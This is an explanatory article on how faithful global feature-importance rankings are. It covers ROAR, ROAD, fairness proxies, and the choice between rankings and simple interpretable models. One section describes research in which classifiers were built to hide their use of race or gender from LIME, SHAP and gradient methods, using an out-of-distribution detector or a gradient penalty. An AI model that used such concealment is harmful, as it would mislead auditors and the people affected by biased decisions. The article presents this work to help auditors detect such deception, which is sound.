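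ROAR can also give a low score to a ranking that correctly describes the model. This happens when the model uses one of two identical inputs and, once that input is removed, the retrained model switches to the other. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) reduces the problem by ranking the remaining words again after each removal, so that the second copy moves to the top of the ranking and is removed next.

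Removing different features from each case causes another fault. Removing the pixels that form a handwritten 4 leaves a hole in the shape of a 4, and the new network can learn to predict the class from the hole's shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this leak of class information and a later benchmark, ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels. A global ranking avoids the leak because every case loses the same columns.

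Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that ROAD does not fix. Blurring the importance scores before applying the test improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. This happens because accuracy also depends on the shape of the removed area. When half of each bird photograph was removed as scattered random pixels, a retrained network was still 71% accurate. When the half was a single random rectangle, accuracy was 28%, though neither pattern had anything to do with the network.

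Rankings of columns probably have a similar weakness. If a ranking places all the correlated features next to each other, the test removes their shared information early and accuracy drops sharply, whichever of them the model used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) nevertheless calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests, because it controls for unrealistic inputs. ROAR is also feasible for the 23 chia features. The analyst would remove the top feature, then the top two, then the top three and so on, retrain each time, and compare the results with those for many random removal orders.

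Agreement between methods is a weaker test than either of these. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a network into an equivalent tree and computes importance from the exact formula at each leaf. Scores from common methods such as SHAP resembled one another but differed considerably from the exact scores. Methods can therefore agree with one another without matching an exact calculation. This does not prove the common methods wrong, because the exact scores also use one particular definition of importance.

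### A low score for a protected attribute

Auditors often want to know whether a model discriminates by a protected attribute such as gender or race. A ranking with gender at the bottom does not rule this out. Suppose a bank's model has gender among its inputs but approves all applicants with at least five years in their current job and no others, and 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants meet that condition. Shuffling gender would not change any of the model's decisions, and its weights may be exactly zero, but men would still be twice as likely as women to get a loan.

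Years in the job acts as a proxy here, a feature that carries some of the same information as the protected one. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, mention that recording someone as a "husband" or "wife" reveals their gender. They also construct a small example in which the model does not respond to gender, yet it approves both men who deserve approval and rejects the only woman who does.

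Whether the 30-point gap is unfair depends on the standard. Dimanov and colleagues use three common ones: equal approval rates, equal approval rates among those who deserve approval, and equal accuracy. A model usually cannot meet all three, but each can be checked without an importance score by comparing the model's decisions for real men and women. *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (2022) takes this direct approach, with a method that searches the data for the group a model treats worst.

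A high score for an input that does not affect the outcome does not show that the model is flawed either. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age would get a clearly positive permutation score, and a model without it would make more mistakes about older patients.

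### Models trained to conceal what they use

Someone who expects an audit can go further and build a model that hides which inputs it relies on. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that many explanation methods work by altering records. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear model to the predictions for them. These copies often look unlike any real record, so a program can learn to recognise them.

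Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to tell real records from altered ones and used it to choose which of two rules to apply. Real records went to a rule that decided by race or gender alone, while altered records went to a harmless rule based on a decoy feature. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which this scheme kept the protected attribute from ranking first.

| Data | Attribute that decides | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Decisions still discriminatory in the SHAP version |
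|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows how often the disguised classifier agreed with the openly discriminatory one on real cases. The two always agreed when the disguise was designed to fool LIME. They agreed less often when it was designed to fool SHAP, because the forest sometimes misclassified a real person's record as an altered one, and the disguised classifier then applied the harmless rule.

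Slack and colleagues did not test permutation importance, but it also depends on altered records. If race is closely tied to other features, shuffling it produces unusual combinations that a detector could recognise. The model could then switch to a rule that gives much the same answers without using race. An auditor could use Foote and Krizanc's test for extrapolation to spot this risk. The trick fails if race is unrelated to the other features, because shuffled records then look exactly like real ones.

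Most of the replies have tried to fix the same weakness. *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) proposes one defence and cites earlier ones, including better ways of sampling the altered records. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the experiment on criminal defendants' records and proposes another defence. Slack and colleagues' results suggest that realistic sampling should help, since both LIME and SHAP ranked race first whenever the detector could not tell altered records from real ones.

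Dimanov and colleagues concealed a network's reliance on a protected feature without any detector. They took a trained network and trained it further with an added penalty on the slope of the error with respect to that feature. They tried this on ten combinations of data set and feature, such as gender in census records of income. Accuracy on test cases fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and 7% to 19% of predictions changed. In the census data, the number of people for whom SHAP placed gender among the top five features fell from about 3,800 to practically none. With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29. The extra training also worked against the four other methods they tried, all based on gradients.

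The differences between groups grew, shrank or stayed about the same depending on the data and the fairness standard, and the networks did not become fair. The published version, *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), argues that the networks still used the protected feature, since they were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant.

A network's output can depend on an input even though its gradient for that input is zero at every record, if the output is flat where the data lie and steep in between. Suppose gender is 0 or 1 in every record, and the predicted chance of approval is 0.3 near 0 and 0.7 near 1. The slope is zero at both values, so gradients miss the difference. Shuffling gender would reveal the difference, because it replaces some zeros with ones. Dimanov and colleagues did not include permutation importance among their six methods, and it might well fail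 too if the network were penalised for responding to shuffled values.

People can also use a sound explanation method to mislead deliberately. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies simple stand-in models that closely imitate an unfair model while appearing fair themselves. According to the paper, these stand-ins also work on cases and models other than those they were built for, which makes them hard to detect.

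An auditor should therefore start by comparing decisions and error rates between groups on real records. The auditor can then change only the protected attribute in each record to see whether the model responds to it directly, and try to predict the attribute from the other features to see how well they act as proxies for it. The auditor should use importance scores last, as a clue to which features produce a gap already found.

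### Rankings or simpler models

The best argument for global rankings is practical. They take little time, work for any classifier, and sometimes make a mistake easy to spot. Someone who saw protein at the top of the chia ranking might check the records and discover that whole batches of seeds shared the same protein value.

A ranking gives little information about how a model turns its inputs into predictions. Suppose one lamp is on when its two switches differ, and another is on when they match. Perfect models of the two lamps make opposite predictions in every case, but each switch has a permutation score of 0.5 in both models, so the ranking can't be used to work out what either model will predict.

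The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are simple by design instead of explaining complex ones after the fact. In Slack and colleagues' summary of the argument, such explanations need not match what the model computes. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would amount to a second copy of it, so it makes more sense to start with a model that people can read. Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features.

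A short decision tree supports several claims that a ranking cannot. Anyone can see which features it never tests, follow a single case from top to bottom, and check which value would have changed the label. The tree is also its own explanation, so there is no separate one to manipulate. Molnar and colleagues point out that larger models lose this advantage, since a deep tree or a linear model with hundreds of features and interactions is hardly readable.

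Haufe and colleagues object that people can draw wrong conclusions even from small models. In the blood pressure example, a linear model would give age a negative weight, and a doctor who could read the whole formula might still conclude that growing older protects against the disease. The bank's rule about five years in a job is also simple, but it does not mention gender, so reading it does not show whether it affects men and women differently. People can see what a simple model does with its inputs, but claims about groups of people and about the world still need the group comparisons and experiments in the table.
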